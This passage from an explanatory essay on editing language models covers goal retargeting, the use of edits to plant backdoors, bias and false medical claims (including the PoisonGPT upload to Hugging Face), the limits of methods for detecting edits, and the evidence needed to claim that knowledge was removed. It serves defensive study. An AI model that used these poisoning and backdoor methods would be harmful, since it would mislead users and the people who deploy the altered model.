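John Wentworth has made a more ambitious proposal, called retargeting the search. Suppose a capable model works by searching for ways to achieve a goal. If researchers could find where the model represents that goal, they could replace the goal and leave the rest of the model alone. Another argument for editing is that people can't always judge a model's work. Training a model on readers' ratings of its economics papers might make the papers more persuasive without making them more accurate. If researchers understood the weights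 well enough, they could in principle edit them to improve accuracy alone.

Both arguments rely on knowledge that researchers don't have. Causal tracing hasn't reliably shown which layer to edit to change even a single fact, and a goal is probably harder to find. The edit against orders to lie comes closest to a test, and it did not make models more honest in general.

The essay therefore recommends research on editing goals and actions as well as facts. It suggests testing edited models in text-based games that require a series of decisions. It also suggests having a program choose edits by their effect on behaviour, so that nobody has to list every relevant fact by hand.

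### Edits made to deceive

The features that make editing attractive to a developer also help someone who wants to plant a falsehood. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that editing is a serious safety risk because it is easy to obtain, needs little computation, works well and is hard to notice. Free software lets people with little programming experience edit many different models. Once its second network has been trained, MEND can change ten facts in a model with seven billion weights in less than seven seconds. MEMIT needs no such training and takes just under three minutes.

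Youssef and colleagues collected studies that used editing to do harm:

- In one, 15 training examples and two minutes of computing were enough to plant a backdoor, which survived later fine-tuning. A bank that used such a model to assess loans might approve any application containing the trigger.
- In another, adding one sentence with a gender bias to Llama 3 also increased its bias in most other categories tested, which included race and religion.
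- A third study found that editing in one unethical answer made a model give more unethical answers on other topics.
- Researchers also planted false medical claims. Common-sense falsehoods, such as boiled garlic water curing COVID-19, were easier to insert than obscure ones.

Barez and colleagues share the concern and call editing a "double-edged challenge". They expect harmful edits to become harder to detect as editing becomes more precise.

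Edits that damage a model may still be useful to an attacker, who may need only one edit and can try many, then publish a copy in which one works. A planted falsehood also does harm even if it appears in only some conversations, whereas a developer's correction has to hold in all of them. Youssef and colleagues answer the objection about damage differently, by saying that researchers have fixed many of the side effects. That is too optimistic about long series of edits, several of which ruined models in later tests.

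A second objection is that most people use closed models, which outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer to run models themselves. Their readers and customers may then encounter false information without knowing that it came from a model. An employee with access to a closed model's weights could also edit them.

Youssef and colleagues think targeted edits are harder to catch than the mistakes and bias already present in unedited models, because tests for bias and misinformation usually look for broad patterns. This is a plausible reply to critics who could say the risk isn't new. A falsehood about one politician or one medicine would rarely come up in a general test, and users who did see it would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake.

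### Checking what someone has changed

Public model-sharing sites make it easy to pass on an altered model. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers edited a piece of misinformation into a model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites. According to *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, nobody detected the edit until the researchers told the site.

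A recipient can easily check a download that is supposed to be an exact copy. The original developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, and the recipient can calculate it again. Even one altered weight will almost certainly change the code. But many shared models are supposed to differ from the original. Youssef and colleagues describe a model advertised as better at summarising news. Fine-tuning may have improved its summaries, and the file may also contain edits that favour a political party. A checksum would show that the file had changed, but not whether the changes included political edits.

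Casper and colleagues review three more advanced methods, all of which have serious limits:

- A watermark is a hidden signal in the weights or behaviour that identifies a model. Fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights less precisely can make current watermarks undetectable.
- Heritage inference compares weights to work out which model descends from which. Covering a whole site such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and the methods struggle with models that have several parents.
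- Proof of training uses cryptography to show that a model came from a stated training process. Doing this for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation.

Only proof of training could show that the weights weren't changed in any other way. The other two methods can identify the original model but can't show whether a later change was harmful.

Edits can be detected in some cases. Youssef and colleagues cite a method that uses a model's activations and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones. It works less well on edits made with MALMEN, especially when the facts differ from those used to train the detector. The user also needs a list of facts to check, so Youssef and colleagues called for methods that look for edits in the weights themselves. The same group later made progress on this in their work on tracing and reversing edits.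 They found ROME's edits much easier to trace than AlphaEdit's, so how easily an edit can be traced depends on the method the attacker chooses.

They also propose models that anyone could use but only holders of a secret key could edit without damaging them. Such a lock would face the same difficulty as other attempts to make weights hard to change. Another proposal is a voluntary badge for publishers who disclose their edits. Honest publishers might use it, which would help users choose, but someone hiding a malicious edit could also claim the badge unless the site checked.

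For now, the most practical protection is to download models from the original developer, verify the files and test the models on questions that matter for the intended use. For models already in use, Barez and colleagues recommend access controls and auditable records, which would also help to catch an insider.

### What a claim of removal should include

A developer who tests only a few prompts may wrongly believe that an edit has removed something. Barez and colleagues describe a similar mistake in studies of how models work, where researchers examine part of a model, find nothing dangerous and call the whole model safe. They recommend that researchers report how much they examined and with what tools. A claim that an edit has removed something should rest on five kinds of evidence.

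| Evidence | What the developer should report | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Varied inputs | Results for rewordings, narrower terms, other languages, long conversations and automated searches | A model edited to erase vehicles still draws a car |
| Side effects | Scores on related subjects, reasoning, refusals and ordinary requests | The model refuses every harmless request |
| Unrelated changes | Results after several kinds of harmless fine-tuning | The knowledge returns after training on Wikipedia text |
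| Relearning | The data, methods, number of steps and number of attempts, with the best result | Training on some facts brings back others |
| A never-taught model | Results of the same relearning on a model that never learned the subject | The edited model recovers much faster |

Tests should also cover changes other than fine-tuning. Many users quantize a model, rounding its weights so it fits on a smaller computer. Others merge it with another model or prune weights that seem unimportant. Casper and colleagues list all three among the changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, and note that researchers have rarely tested tamper-resistant methods against them.

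As Qi and colleagues suggested, the claim should state what the safeguard has withstood. For example, others could check and try to beat a claim that accuracy on held-out questions stayed below 35% in 20 attempts, each with up to 5,000 training steps on a named set of texts. A developer that has tested only prompts should say that the model no longer expresses the knowledge, not that the knowledge is gone.

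Comparing the edited model with one that was never taught the subject helps show how completely the edit removed the knowledge and how much protection removal can give. If the edited model reaches 60% accuracy after 50 steps of relearning and the never-taught model needs 1,000, relearning takes only a twentieth of the training needed to teach the subject from scratch. If both models need 50 steps, the edit may have worked as well as it could, but it gives little protection because the subject is easy to teach. The developer should search for the best step size for each model, since Rosati and colleagues showed that step size strongly affects the speed of recovery.

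Training a second large model for comparison is expensive. A developer could use a smaller model instead, though the result might not hold for the large one. A provider that never releases its weights needs less evidence, because its users can't retrain the model. It should still run a short relearning test, which Che and colleagues found to give a conservative estimate of what users might recover through prompts.

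Few developers have published evidence of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, at least briefly, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happened when someone fine-tuned it for harm. Developers may have done work they didn't report, but users can't rely on that.

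The Chinese company Moonshot published a useful comparison in October 2026. Its Kimi site describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company found this extra training was making the model better at exploiting software flaws. Before releasing the weights, it removed security-related material from two later stages of training. On an internal test of writing working exploits, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

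This was filtering, not an edit, but developers could report edits in the same way. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, though the released model could still do most of the tasks. Maier welcomes the comparison because such comparisons are rare, but notes that outsiders can't check a company's internal test. The test also covers the model only as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would reverse the 9.5-point increase in failures.
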